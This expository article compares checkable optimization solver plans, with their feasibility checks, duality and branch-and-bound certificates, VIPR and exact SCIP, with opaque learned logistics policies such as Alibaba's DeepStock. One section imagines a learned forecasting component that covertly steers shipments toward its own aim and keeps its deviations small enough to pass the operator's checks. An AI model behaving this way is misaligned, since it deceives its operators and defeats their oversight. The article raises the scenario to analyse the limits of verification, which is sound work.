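# Verifiable solver plans and opaque learned policies in logistics

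## What solvers and learned policies do in logistics

Logistics is the work of storing goods and moving them to where people need them. Much of it consists of daily decisions, such as how many cases a warehouse orders, which depot serves which shop, and in what sequence a van visits its addresses. Companies use two broad kinds of software for these decisions, and many systems now combine them. An optimization solver is a program that searches for a good plan in a mathematical model that people have written. A learned policy is a trained model, usually a neural network, that maps the current situation directly to an action.

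Solvers and learned policies differ in what the operator, the company relying on the decisions, can check afterwards. Anyone who has the model can test a solver's plan against every rule in it. Some solvers also prove that the plan is the cheapest possible or close to it, but a learned policy usually comes with no such proof.

### Models and solvers

A mathematical model, or formulation, consists of variables, constraints and an objective. The variables are the quantities someone has to choose. The constraints are the conditions an acceptable choice must satisfy, and the objective is the quantity to minimize or maximize, usually cost. An instance is a formulation with all the numbers filled in, such as those for tomorrow's deliveries.

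For example, a company might have two depots, A and B, and two stores, 1 and 2. Each depot holds 60 pallets and each store needs 50. Moving a pallet from depot A to store 1 costs 4, and moving one along any of the other three routes costs 5.

| Cost per pallet | Store 1 | Store 2 | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot A | 4 | 5 | 60 |
| Depot B | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| Need | 50 | 50 | |

Write A1 for the number of pallets that go from depot A to store 1, and A2, B1 and B2 in the same way. The model is then:

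- minimize 4·A1 + 5·A2 + 5·B1 + 5·B2
- stock: A1 + A2 ≤ 60 and B1 + B2 ≤ 60
- needs: A1 + B1 ≥ 50 and A2 + B2 ≥ 50
- no variable is negative

A plan is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. If depot B sends 50 pallets to store 1 and depot A sends 50 to store 2, the plan is feasible and costs 500. Supplying store 1 from A and store 2 from B instead costs 450, the lowest cost of any feasible plan.

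Models in commercial use have the same parts in much larger numbers. *Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization* (Venkatachalam, 2025) describes one for a US retailer whose goods take 14 to 20 weeks to arrive from offshore factories. Because of these lead times, the retailer's distribution centers have to transfer stock to one another when a forecast is wrong. The variables are the number of units of each item moved between centers in each period. The constraints set a minimum transfer size and forbid transfers in "frozen" periods, which are too close to the demand for plans to change. The objective rewards safety stock and subtracts penalties for unmet demand and a fixed cost for shipments. Some of the variables can only be yes or no, which makes the model a mixed-integer program. *Artificial Intelligence in Supply Chain Optimization* (Galande, Mohammadi Jozani and Büyüktahtakın,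 2025) found this type, the most common in the field, in 134 of the 199 studies it reviewed.

An exact solver searches a model for the best plan and also produces a bound, a proved limit that no feasible plan can beat. A typical task is the transportation problem, and the two-depot example is a small case of it. *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (Schrijver, 2012) describes how A.N. Tolstoi planned cargo on the Soviet railways in 1930, with 10 sources, 68 destinations and 155 links between them. For each source, Tolstoi listed the destinations to which it was the closest or second-closest supplier, then allocated its cargo according to the difference between those two distances. His plan came to 395,052 kiloton-kilometers, and the exact solver CPLEX has since confirmed that no plan does better.

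A heuristic solver also searches for a good plan, but it produces no bound. The parcel company UPS uses one, called ORION, to put a driver's stops in order. There are far too many possible sequences to try them all, so ORION looks for answers that are "good enough", according to TDU's *The Astronomical Math Behind UPS' New Tool to Deliver Packages Faster*. Such answers can still be valuable, since driving one mile less per driver per day saves UPS $50 million a year, according to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*. UPS can confirm that an ORION route visits every address and can add up its miles, but those checks don't show whether a much shorter route exists.

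### Learned policies and hybrid systems

Replenishment, or deciding how much stock to reorder, is a standard task for a learned policy. The policy's inputs are the stock on hand, orders already on their way, recent sales and perhaps the weather or a coming promotion, and its output is an order quantity. Developers often train the policy by reinforcement learning. It places orders in a simulation and receives a reward or penalty for the result, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make well-rewarded orders more likely.

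The older method is an order-up-to rule, which tops stock up to a fixed level. If the level is 80 and the warehouse has 55 cases on hand or on order, the rule orders 25, and a clerk can see why. A neural network might also order 25. Anyone with a copy of the network can run it again and get the same number, but this does not show that 25 was a sensible order. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a 2026 vision statement with contributions from 42 researchers, practitioners and technology leaders, says order-up-to rules are still the standard methods in practice. It says the case for learning is strongest when the policy must weigh many inputs at once, the constraints are complex, or conditions keep changing. Training a policy for such settings takes large amounts of data and extensive simulation.

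A hybrid system combines a learned component with a solver. In the most familiar arrangement, called predict-then-optimize, a trained model forecasts what each store will need, and the solver plans shipments as if the forecasts were correct. In the two-depot example, the model would supply the two 50s. Better forecasts do not always produce better plans, because many decisions come in whole units such as trucks and routes, so a small forecasting error can lead the solver to a quite different plan.

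In their abstract, Galande and colleagues name two main roles for learning in this literature, estimating the inputs of an optimization model and producing solutions. Their counts also show a third. Learning helped to find the solution in 97 studies, estimated parameters such as demand, cost or travel time in 58, and shaped the formulation in 76, for example by inferring constraints from data. A study could fall into more than one category. Researchers mostly use learning to produce routes or shape the model in vehicle routing, and to estimate inputs in broader supply-chain planning. Galande and colleagues searched for studies only up to September 2024 and found just one on generative AI, so their counts largely predate the agent systems that companies run today.

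When learning supplies the inputs, a solver still produces the final plan, and the operator can test that plan against the optimization model. This test does not show whether the learned inputs are accurate. When learning produces the solution itself, the operator may have no bound for judging how close it is to optimal. Galande and colleagues describe learned routing as fast and high in quality, but often hard to interpret and not guaranteed to find the best answer.

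### Verifiable, interpretable, reliable

An output is verifiable if someone can check a stated claim about it, such as "this plan is feasible" or "no plan costs less than 450". It is interpretable if a person can follow the reasons for it. A method is reliable if it usually works. People often confuse these properties, but each can be present without the others.

Tolstoi's method shows that a planner can reach the right answer without verifying it. He had found the best plan, but his test was too weak to prove it. He checked a number of loops of sources and destinations around which he might shift cargo to save distance, found no saving and declared the plan optimal. Schrijver calculates that a plan of 397,226 kiloton-kilometers, about half a percent worse, could have passed the same checks.

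A plan can be verifiable and still confuse the people who have to carry it out. Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Selection for Data-driven Explainable Optimization*, point out that the mathematical conditions that prove a solution optimal mean little to non-experts. The retailer's planners in Venkatachalam's study had the same trouble with solver output, which they received as variables and objective values. Users question even a result as simple as the shortest path between two places and try alternatives, according to *EXALT* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining such results.

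*UPS driving performance by optimizing driver behavior*, from Harvard's D3, reports that drivers found early ORION routes "illogical". For example, a customer with a steady daily pickup would see the driver at a different time each day. The article calls the routes mathematically optimal, but ORION uses a heuristic, which does not guarantee the best route. The drivers' complaint did not depend on the mileage. UPS changed the system to explain some of its suggestions and used the drivers' comments to make the routes more practical.

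Aigner and colleagues make explainability computable by counting a plan as explainable if it resembles plans people have used in similar circumstances. Their model balances cost against this resemblance, so an operator may pay somewhat more for a plan that planners recognize. Venkatachalam leaves the plan unchanged and adds a large language model that summarizes the solver's results for analysts, managers or executives. The summaries help people interpret the results but not verify them, since a fluent summary is easy to follow whether or not it is accurate.

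Verification is limited because it always concerns a particular written claim. In Venkatachalam's paper, for example, the printed equation that carries stock from one period to the next adds the units a center receives and subtracts demand, but it has no term for the units a center sends away. This is probably a slip in the write-up. A solver using this equation would not deduct transferred units from the sender's stock, so its plan could pass every check against the model and still rely on goods that do not exist.

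### How far automated decisions reach

These distinctions matter more when trucks move without a person reviewing each decision, as is now normal at some companies. In August 2025, the American logistics company C.H. Robinson launched the Lean AI Planner, a system of AI agents (C.H. Robinson, 2025). The company reported that by June 2026 its technology was autonomously handling 92% of its 4PL shipments worldwide (C.H. Robinson, 2026). A 4PL, or fourth-party logistics provider, manages a customer's whole shipping operation, including the carriers. The system handles a shipment from the creation of the order to delivery. It chooses the carrier and route, deals with exceptions and pays the carrier.

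The 92% covers only the 4PL business, which handles part of the roughly 37 million shipments C.H. Robinson manages each year. Jordan Kass, who heads the division, told FreightWaves in *C.H. Robinson's next AI step* that the technology would spread to other parts of the business, including the traditional freight brokerage. C.H. Robinson has also announced agents for ocean shipping, air freight and customs. Some suggest ports and inland routes, and one chooses the center where small loads are combined. The company says human oversight remains.

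A second system, the Lean AI Engineer, studies the results and looks for improvements. Kass described the pair as a closed loop that repairs itself "without an alert or a human noticing a problem first". One early customer learned that a fixed weekly shipping schedule would cut its loads by 17% across 20 locations and save over $1 million a year. The company's release presents that saving as a projection, but Computer Weekly's *Tracking AI in the supply chain* reports that the customer "realised" it. An operator would want to know which it was, but could not tell from the recommendation itself.

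It is also hard to tell from outside what kind of software makes these decisions. C.H. Robinson's June release describes hundreds of interconnected AI agents and does not mention an optimization solver, though the system could well use one or more. Thomas O'Connor of the research firm Gartner complained to Computer Weekly about this vagueness across the industry: "What kind of AI are people talking about?" The answer matters for checking because a proof about a solver's plan covers only the solver's part of the work, and an operator who does not know where that part begins and ends cannot know what the proof covers.

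### Error, attack and hidden manipulation

Suppose a trained model forecasts the stores' needs in the two-depot example, and it predicts that store 2 will need 70 pallets tomorrow when the true figure is 50. The depots hold 120 pallets in total, so a feasible plan still exists. The solver finds the cheapest one, which costs 550. The plan is correct for the numbers the solver received, but the company spends 100 on moving 20 pallets that nobody needs.

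The forecast could be wrong by accident. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* warns that models can degrade silently as incoming data drift away from their training data. An intruder could also have changed the figure, and the same statement notes that closer links between AI systems increase the risk of unauthorized access. Operators have familiar defenses against both, monitoring and retraining models to counter drift and controlling access to keep intruders out.

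Hidden manipulation, a different cause, can also produce the same wrong number. It occurs when a component steers decisions toward an aim the operator did not choose, while appearing to do its assigned task. Here the forecaster would be inflating store 2's figure to serve some other end, such as sending more freight through depot B. A component has an aim in this sense if its outputs consistently favor some result and adapt to keep favoring it when circumstances change, whether or not it has an inner life.

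A drifting model's mistakes don't depend on what the operator checks, so some will probably be large or odd enough for someone to notice. A manipulating component may select only deviations that pass the checks. It could forecast 70 pallets, which looks like a busy day, rather than 700, which would make the instance infeasible and prompt a planner to investigate. It also needs no break-in, because the operator installed it and gave it access to the data.

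A hybrid system therefore combines a solver, whose work the operator can check, with a learned policy that the operator mostly cannot check. Every plan has to pass through the solver before a truck leaves the yard, but the operator needs to know whether being able to check the solver's work offers protection when another component is untrustworthy.

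## How a solver's plan is checked

An exact solver reports that its plan satisfies every constraint and that no feasible plan costs less. Anyone with the model and the plan can check feasibility. Checking optimality takes extra data, because one plan contains no information about all the others. Pandey (2026) observes in *The Refutation Gap* that checking effort tends to go into feasibility, which was already easy to check. Other people can run and inspect a solution, but they often have to trust the solver when it reports that no better one exists.

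### Checking feasibility

A reader can check feasibility by substituting the plan's numbers into each constraint. In the two-depot example, the cheaper plan sends 50 pallets from depot A to store 1 and 50 from depot B to store 2. Each depot ships 50, which is within its stock of 60. Each store receives the 50 it needs, and no quantity is negative. Substituting the same numbers into the objective gives 4×50 + 5×50 = 450, which confirms the cost.

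Checking a plan against the constraints takes one multiplication and one addition for each place where a variable appears in a constraint. The work therefore grows in proportion to the size of the written model, regardless of how long the solver took to find the plan. A laptop can do the arithmetic for ten million of these appearances in well under a second. The person checking does not need to know which program produced the plan.

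In routing problems, the substitution can be sensitive to small differences in the data. *KAYROS* (Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver for delivery routes on which travel times change with the time of day. To find when a van reaches its tenth customer, a checker has to calculate ten travel times in sequence, each depending on the previous arrival time. A tiny difference in the data can then decide whether the van arrives before the customer's time window closes. The classic test instances for this problem come from a program that multiplies distances by ten and cuts off the decimals, a step its users had never published as data. When Rascoussier and colleagues recomputed the distances at full precision, 11 of 146 published best-known solutions became infeasible. They now distribute the exact numbers, and one fixed checking program recomputes the cost of every route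 their solver returns. An operator also needs to share exact data and use a fixed checker, because two people can only agree that a plan is feasible if they use the same instance.

### Proving that no plan costs less

In the two-depot example, a short argument shows that 450 is the lowest possible cost. Give each pallet delivered to store 1 a price of 4 and each pallet delivered to store 2 a price of 5, and set the price at both depots to 0. Then compare the price at the end of each link with the cost of using it:

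| Link | Cost per pallet | Price at the store |
|---|---|---|
| A to 1 | 4 | 4 |
| A to 2 | 5 | 5 |
| B to 1 | 5 | 4 |
| B to 2 | 5 | 5 |

The price never exceeds the cost. Since no quantity is negative, replacing costs by prices can only lower the total, so for every feasible plan:

- cost = 4·A1 + 5·A2 + 5·B1 + 5·B2
- cost ≥ 4·A1 + 5·A2 + 4·B1 + 5·B2
- cost ≥ 4·(A1 + B1) + 5·(A2 + B2)
- cost ≥ 4×50 + 5×50 = 450

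The last line holds because each store must receive at least 50 pallets. The argument applies to every feasible plan, and the plan above costs exactly 450, so it is optimal. The certificate consists of four prices, which a reader can check without knowing how they were found. The plan is not the only optimal one, since depot A could also send its ten spare pallets to store 2 for the same total of 450.

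Depot prices matter when stock is scarce. If depot A held only 40 pallets, the cheapest plan would send all 40 to store 1 and supply the other 60 from depot B, at a cost of 460. Setting both store prices to 5 and charging 1 for each pallet that leaves depot A proves that no plan is cheaper. The store price minus the charge is 4 on links from A and 5 on links from B, which again never exceeds the link's cost. The stores contribute 500 and the charge subtracts at most 40, so every plan costs at least 460.

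The general form works for any model with a linear objective and linear constraints. Write the model as: minimize c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0, where x is the list of variables, c their costs, and each row of A and b one constraint. (A "≤" constraint fits after multiplying both sides by −1.) Now choose one non-negative multiplier for each constraint, collected in y, such that yᵀA ≤ c. Every feasible x then satisfies

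c·x ≥ (yᵀA)x = yᵀ(Ax) ≥ yᵀb.

By weak duality, any multipliers that meet the condition give a valid bound, though not always a good one. With a price of 4 at both stores, the bound in the original example is only 400, so the 450 plan would have an optimality gap of 12.5% even though it is optimal.

If the variables may take fractional values, the model is a linear program, and by a companion theorem the best multipliers give a bound equal to the lowest cost. Every optimal plan for a linear program therefore has a certificate as simple as this one. A list of 78 prices, one for each source and each destination, would have supplied the proof of optimality that Tolstoi's railway plan lacked.

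Multipliers can also prove that an instance has no feasible plan. If a forecast put store 2's need at 700 pallets, adding the two need constraints would require at least 750 pallets to move, while adding the two stock constraints would allow at most 120. Together, the constraints would imply 120 ≥ 750, and this contradiction proves, without any search, that no plan is feasible.

### Whole numbers and branch and bound

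Prices alone are often not enough to check a plan when decisions come in whole units. Suppose a company has to send 70 pallets to a store. A large truck carries 40 pallets and costs 300, and a small one carries 30 and costs 240. If L is the number of large trucks and S is the number of small ones, the problem is to minimize 300·L + 240·S subject to 40·L + 30·S ≥ 70, where L and S are whole numbers of at least 0.

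A solver first drops the requirement that the number of trucks be whole. This gives a linear program called the relaxation, whose cheapest solution is 1.75 large trucks at a cost of 525. The relaxation also allows every real plan, so no real plan can cost less than 525, which is called the bound. One truck of each size carries exactly 70 pallets and costs 540. This is 15 more than the bound, a gap of 15/525, or about 2.9%. Nobody can tell from the gap alone whether the plan is too expensive or the bound is too low.

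Branch and bound settles this by splitting the problem into two cases, at most one large truck or at least two, which together exclude 1.75. With at most one large truck, the cheapest answer to the relaxation is one truck of each size, at 540. With at least two, the cost is at least 600. Every plan belongs to one of these cases, so no plan costs less than 540 and the gap is closed.

Larger models need the same step many times. The solver picks a variable with a fractional value, splits on it, solves the relaxation of each new case, and repeats. It stops splitting a case, which then becomes a leaf of the search tree, for one of three reasons:

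- The relaxation has no solution, so the case contains no plan.
- The answer to the relaxation is already in whole numbers.
- The case's bound is no better than the best plan found so far.

In *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, Hoen and Gleixner (2024) note that any order of splitting leads to a correct result. The solver can go wrong only by closing a case it should have kept open.

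A solver often stops before the gap reaches zero. According to Hoen and Gleixner, commercial solvers stop by default at a gap between 0.01% and 0.0001%. At 0.01%, a plan that costs $1 million could be up to about $100 more expensive than the cheapest one. A plan reported as "optimal" is therefore within the stopping gap but may not be the cheapest, though few shippers would mind so small a difference.

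The number of cases, and so the length of a proof that lists them all, can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Complexity theory gives a reason to expect that no proof method keeps proofs short for every instance, where "short" means that the length grows at most polynomially with the size of the instance. For whole-number models in general, a yes answer to the question "is there a plan costing less than 540?" always has a short proof, namely the plan, so the question is in the class NP. The class coNP contains the questions whose no answers always have short proofs. Because this question is among the hardest in NP, NP and coNP would be the same class if its no answers always had short proofs too, and most complexity theorists expect that the classes differ.

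That expectation concerns the worst case. Particular instances often have short proofs, and the truck example has one that doesn't split into cases. The cost is always 60 times the whole number 5·L + 4·S. Since the cost is at least 525, this whole number is at least 8.75 and therefore at least 9, so the cost is at least 60×9 = 540.

### Why "optimal" on a screen is not a certificate

A solver displays "optimal" after a long computation that the operator has not seen. Rounding or programming errors can make that computation go wrong.

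Nearly all solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest, so they accept small violations of a plan's constraints. Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner (2024) explain in *MIP-DD* that the open-source solver SCIP divides a violation by the size of the numbers in the constraint (or by 1 if they are smaller) and accepts the violation if the result is below a tolerance, normally one millionth. For a depot with 60 pallets, a plan could ship up to 0.00006 of a pallet more than the depot holds, which is harmless.

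Models that mix very large and very small numbers can cause errors. Modelers often write the rule that a closed depot ships nothing as "shipments ≤ 1,000,000 × open", where "open" is 1 or 0. A solver that treats 0.000001 as zero can give "open" that value, and the plan can then send one pallet through a closed depot without including the cost of opening it.

Hoen and Gleixner measured how often such effects matter. They ran SCIP as a plain branch-and-bound solver and rechecked each case it closed, called a leaf, in exact arithmetic. All of SCIP's decisions were correct on 55 of the 57 instances that earlier researchers had chosen as easy, and on 25 of the 50 instances chosen for their numerical difficulty. SCIP wrongly closed about 0.0002% of leaves in the easy set and 0.005% in the difficult one. On one instance, it closed 39 of 688,018 leaves wrongly but still reported the right optimum.

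When errors did affect the answer, the effect could be large. For one difficult instance, SCIP reported an optimal cost of about 11,209, when the true optimum is about 113,091. It had accepted a plan that slightly violated the constraints and that no small correction could repair. Substituting this plan into the constraints using exact arithmetic would reveal the violation. That check would not catch the error in another instance, where SCIP reported that no feasible plan exists, although there is one with a cost of 200.

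Setting a tolerance of one billionth removed many of the bad plans but also made the searches longer and left at least one result impossible to verify. Hoen and Gleixner conclude that floating-point solvers are generally robust on well-behaved input. Their experiment left out most of the simplification and cutting steps that full solvers use, so it does not give an error rate for commercial software.

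Tighter tolerances do nothing about programming errors. SCIP grew from about 704,000 lines of code to more than a million in ten years. Hoen and colleagues built MIP-DD to track down bugs in such large programs. The tool takes an instance on which a solver fails, deletes constraints and variables, and keeps each deletion if the failure persists. In about 48 minutes, it reduced one instance from 3,117 variables and 1,293 constraints to 7 variables and 4 constraints, small enough to work through by hand. Developers fixed 51 documented bugs in mixed-integer programming between two SCIP versions, 24 of them with MIP-DD's help. A user had reported one wrong answer more than three years before its cause was found. A routine that simplifies the model had calculated the largest possible value of an expression as 153,600 instead of 313,600.

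Without a certificate, an operator can run several solvers and check whether their results match. A match is reassuring, but different programs can share a mistake. Each additional solver also has to solve the whole problem again.

### A certificate as a list of small steps

The alternative is for the solver to write down its reasoning in a form that a much simpler program can follow. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2017), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, designed a file format for this purpose, called VIPR. A VIPR file contains the model, the claim to prove, any plans that support the claim, and a numbered list of derived statements. Each statement must follow from earlier ones by one of a few rules:

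- Assume: introduce a condition that defines a case.
- Combine: add up earlier statements with suitable multipliers, as in the price argument.
- Round: if the left side must be a whole number, round the right side to a whole number.
- Unsplit: if a statement holds in both of two cases that together cover everything, keep it and drop the case conditions.

A certificate for the truck example begins with two facts from the model, "need" (40·L + 30·S ≥ 70) and "sign" (S ≥ 0). It then has five lines:

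| Line | Statement | Reason | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ≤ 1 | assume | line 1 |
| 2 | 300·L + 240·S ≥ 540 | 8 × need − 20 × line 1 | line 1 |
| 3 | L ≥ 2 | assume | line 3 |
| 4 | 300·L + 240·S ≥ 600 | 300 × line 3 + 240 × sign | line 3 |
| 5 | 300·L + 240·S ≥ 540 | unsplit lines 2 and 4 | nothing |

To verify line 2, a checker multiplies the need by 8, which gives 320·L + 240·S ≥ 560. Since L is at most 1, subtracting 20·L lowers the left side by at most 20, so 300·L + 240·S ≥ 540. Line 4 gives a higher bound for the other case, so 540 holds in both. Line 5 depends on no assumption, so it is a bound on every plan.

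The format flattens the search tree into a list that a checker reads from top to bottom, using exact fractions. The checker does not need the solver's reasons for splitting where it did, or any of its search methods. Cheung and colleagues kept the rules few so that others could write their own checkers.

A small checker can still contain mistakes. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, Wood, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave the original VIPR checker a forged certificate for the trivial problem of maximizing the sum of two variables, each 0 or 1. The correct answer is 2, but the certificate listed 1 as the maximum and used a plan with the value 1 as the proof that no plan does better. The checker accepted it. Wood and colleagues think it unlikely that an established solver would write such a file, but a certificate is meant to remove the need to trust its producer,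 so a forgery is a fair test. They defined exactly what makes a VIPR file valid, wrote a logical formula for that definition, verified with proof software that the formula captures it, and built an alternative checker on the formula.

### SCIP's exact mode

Version 10 of SCIP, released in November 2025, can solve mixed-integer linear programs without any tolerances and write a VIPR file as it goes. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, describe the process, which runs as follows:

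1. SCIP reads every number in the instance as an exact fraction. An ordinary solver stores 0.1 as a nearby binary number and so begins with a slightly different problem.
2. A companion program called PaPILO simplifies the model in exact arithmetic. This stage is known as presolving.
3. SCIP solves most relaxations in fast floating-point arithmetic, then corrects each bound so that it is certainly valid. If the correction fails, and at certain points in the search, it calls a slower exact solver.
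4. It splits cases as usual and can add constraints obtained by rounding. Wherever it uses floating-point numbers here, it rounds them in the direction that keeps the result valid.
5. When a heuristic proposes a nearly feasible plan, SCIP rounds the whole-number variables, fixes them, and solves for the remaining ones exactly.
6. If the user has asked for a certificate, SCIP records the model, its best plan, the claimed bounds and the derivation.

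The correction in step 3 can be done by hand. Suppose rounding gave store 1 in the two-depot example a price of 4.0001. This exceeds the cost of the link from depot A by 0.0001, so the proof no longer works. But the link can carry at most 60 pallets, because that is all depot A holds, so the excess is at most 0.006. The faulty prices add up to 450.005, and subtracting 0.006 gives a valid bound of 449.999. This method needs an upper limit on the variable concerned. Without one, SCIP has to try a method that takes more computation.

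The certificate has a gap at step 2 because it proves the bound only for the presolved model, and the VIPR format can't represent presolving. For some models, a separate certificate can cover that stage. SCIP also writes a file for checking its final plan against the original model, so the feasibility check does not depend on presolving.

Users can check the main certificate with a C++ program or with a checker that has been formally proved correct. They still have to trust the checker, the hardware, and that the file contains the model they meant to solve.

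### What certificates cost

Exactness slows SCIP down. In tests on a standard collection with a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 cases and the default mode solved 342, according to Hojny and colleagues. The exact mode took about 7 times as long on cases that all the tested settings could solve, and about 11 times as long on those that at least one setting could solve. Much of the difference comes from techniques that the exact mode does not yet support. When these techniques were switched off in SCIP's default mode, the exact mode took about 2.6 to 3.6 times as long.

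Checking usually takes less time than solving. In the original VIPR experiments, Cheung and colleagues used 39 easy instances that an exact version of SCIP solved both with and without producing certificates. Solving took an average of 23 seconds without certificates and 48 seconds with them, and checking took about 12 seconds. Some of the certificate files contained a lot of unnecessary material. One shrank from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes after a program removed the statements that the conclusion did not depend on.

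The largest recent example comes from mathematics. In *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory*, Looney, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used SCIP 10 to prove one case of Chvátal's conjecture, a statement about families of sets. Their program divided the problem into separate pieces and solved them in parallel. Producing certificates raised the total computing time from a little over 5 hours to about 11 and a half hours. The 38 certificate files took up 14 gigabytes, and checking them all took about 33 minutes.

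An earlier researcher had solved the same case in a single run of just over five days without writing a certificate, and had estimated that one would exceed a terabyte, too large for the checker to handle. Looney and colleagues avoided a certificate of that size partly because the way they divided the problem replaced some of the reasoning that a single run would have had to record. The VIPR files do not cover that reasoning, which rests on theorems in the paper and a script that confirms the pieces cover the whole problem.

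Pandey had 121 results stating the smallest possible size of a certain kind of circuit, all resting on a solver's unverified answers. He then produced checkable proofs for 111 of them and settled the other 10 with a simple counting argument. None of the results changed, but until then he could not have known whether a hidden bug had corrupted some of them. Checking a solver's plans gives an operator the same kind of assurance. It can take longer than solving, and in Pandey's case it took 1.9 times as long.

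### A certified route through 85,900 cities

Routing has a long tradition of proved results. In the traveling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city once. According to a table at the University of Waterloo, the largest problem with a proved solution grew from 49 cities in 1954 to 85,900 in 2006. The 1954 proof was short enough to verify by hand, but the 2006 proof took the exact solver Concorde more than 136 years of processor time, so hardly anyone could check it by repeating the calculation.

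*Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) came with a 32.2-megabyte certificate and a 6,646-line program to check it. The program adds up the tour's length, 142,382,641, and then confirms that no tour is shorter.

The certificate starts from a relaxation in which a "tour" may use fractions of a link, together with 18,312 extra constraints that every real tour satisfies. The simplest kind requires a tour to cross the border around any group of cities at least twice. The checker first confirms that the constraints are all valid. It matches 17,135 of them to a known pattern and checks most of the rest by solving small traveling salesman problems.

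Next the checker uses stored prices, as in the depot example, to calculate a lower bound of about 142,381,678, which is within 0.0007% of the tour's length. The bound also rules out all but 265,259 of the 3.7 billion links, because a tour using any of the excluded links would be longer than the one in hand. Finally, the checker goes through a stored search tree and confirms that the bound at every leaf is above 142,382,640. Since all lengths are whole numbers, no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641.

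The check took about 569 hours on a single processor, roughly a two-thousandth of the solving time. Nearly all of that time went to verifying 826 constraints that matched no known pattern, while checking the bounds at the leaves of the search tree took 70 seconds. The checker doesn't use a linear programming solver, and it stores the dual values as numbers it can add and subtract without rounding. A mistake in Concorde's search could have produced an invalid certificate, but a correct checker would have rejected it.

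Certificates also make it possible to use results from untrusted computers. *Local elimination in the traveling salesman problem* (2023) presents a way to prove that a particular link is not in any optimal tour, and to record the proof. Remote and possibly untrusted computers can search for these proofs, and the main computer runs a shorter verification before it removes any link.

Delivery companies have to plan for many vehicles, limited capacity and time windows, which is harder than planning a single tour. For time-dependent delivery routes, Rascoussier and colleagues publish what they call certificates for 704 of 2,072 instances. They chose 212 instances for comparing solvers and had certificates for 56 of them, but for none of the 84 in that set with 200 or more customers.

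Their certificates are also weaker than the one for the 85,900-city tour. A separate checker confirms the routes' feasibility and cost, but the bounds depend on floating-point tolerances, and verifying them requires rerunning the solver. Rascoussier and colleagues publish a result only if four runs with different settings agree. They acknowledge that runs sharing the same faulty reasoning would also agree, and they have withdrawn some certificates, including two that had passed this test. These are careful reports of a solver's conclusions rather than certificates in the sense of something an independent program can confirm. Pandey writes that combinatorial optimization has largely solved the problem of unproved optimality claims, and he cites a 2026 solver competition with a track that requires certificates. His claim holds for the available tools, but much less for routing practice.

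### Heuristics that return no bound

Planners solve most large routing problems with heuristics, such as the one UPS uses. LKH, a well-known program for the traveling salesman problem, starts with a complete tour and repeatedly replaces a few links with others that make the tour shorter. Hybrid genetic search, a popular method for planning routes for several vehicles, keeps a collection of plans, combines parts of them into new ones, and improves each new plan through small changes. Neither method provides a bound on how far its plan is from the best possible one.

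LKH was the first to find a tour of length 142,382,641 through the 85,900 cities. As with Tolstoi's plan, the tour was found before anyone could prove it was optimal. Concorde's bound later proved that it was.

Without a bound, researchers usually compare a new plan with the best one found so far. They often call the difference a gap, but it is not the optimality gap, because a better plan may exist. Rascoussier and colleagues improved on all 30 reference solutions from one earlier study of time-dependent routing. A program that matched those references would have shown a gap of zero even though better plans existed. An operator who hears that a routing product is "within 1% of the best known" should therefore ask who else has tried to solve the same instance and how much effort they put in.

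Bounds and feasibility checks apply to a plan regardless of what produced it. In the two-depot example, the proof that no plan costs less than 450 holds equally for a plan from CPLEX, a clerk or a neural network. Without a bound, the operator cannot tell how good a feasible route is, whether it came from LKH or a trained network.

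## What can be observed about a learned policy

The company that runs a learned policy can record every decision and measure the results. One of the largest such systems is DeepStock, a policy that the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba uses to reorder the goods it sells on its shopping site Tmall. By October 2025, DeepStock managed all of these goods, which comprised more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or over a million product-warehouse pairs. These figures exclude the stock of other merchants on the site.

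### How DeepStock sets an order

The policy in *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) typically reviews each product every 4 or 7 days, and an order takes 5 or 7 days to arrive. Its network receives 190 numbers about the product, including its category, supplier, profit margin, upcoming promotions and recent social media trends. It also receives the stock on hand and the deliveries already on the way.

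A network could turn these inputs directly into an order quantity. Alibaba's network produces a target level instead, and a fixed formula turns the target into an order:

order = max(target − total stock, 0)

DeepStock calculates orders the way an order-up-to rule does, except that it computes a new target at every review. It subtracts total stock, including goods in transit, from the target, so a target of 80 cases and a total stock of 55 give an order of 25.

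The target is a weighted sum of short-term past demand, long-term past demand, a short-term forecast, a long-term forecast and a constant. The network outputs the five coefficients. For example, if the four demand figures are 30, 20, 40 and 25, their coefficients are 0.5, 0.25, 1 and 0.8, and the constant adds nothing, the target is 15 + 5 + 40 + 20 = 80. Because the demand figures set the scale, one network can serve both a product that sells 10 units a week and one that sells 10,000.

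The formula and the weighted sum make training easier by steering the network away from obvious mistakes, such as a large order for a full warehouse. Alibaba tested versions of the policy on past records of 5,000 products. Without either, the policy's share of out-of-stock days was 10.1 percentage points higher than with both, and it held goods about six days longer.

### Why the formula guarantees nothing

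The formula gives a planner a target level to check, and it is easier to judge whether 80 cases is a sensible level for a product than whether 25 is a sensible order. If the level were fixed, the planner could also rely on each extra case in stock reducing the order by one, until the order reached zero. DeepStock's orders need not follow this rule, because the network takes the stock as an input and can change the target in response.

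Suppose a network without the formula would order *g* cases in some situation. A network with the formula can place the same order by setting its target to total stock + *g*:

order = max(total stock + *g* − total stock, 0) = *g*

The weighted sum does not prevent this, since the network can set the four demand coefficients to zero and build the whole target from the constant. Because the quantity *g* can depend on the inputs in any way, the formula does not rule out any ordering rule. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the network can in principle "learn to undo these mappings". They regard this as an advantage, because the formula guides training without limiting what the network can represent.

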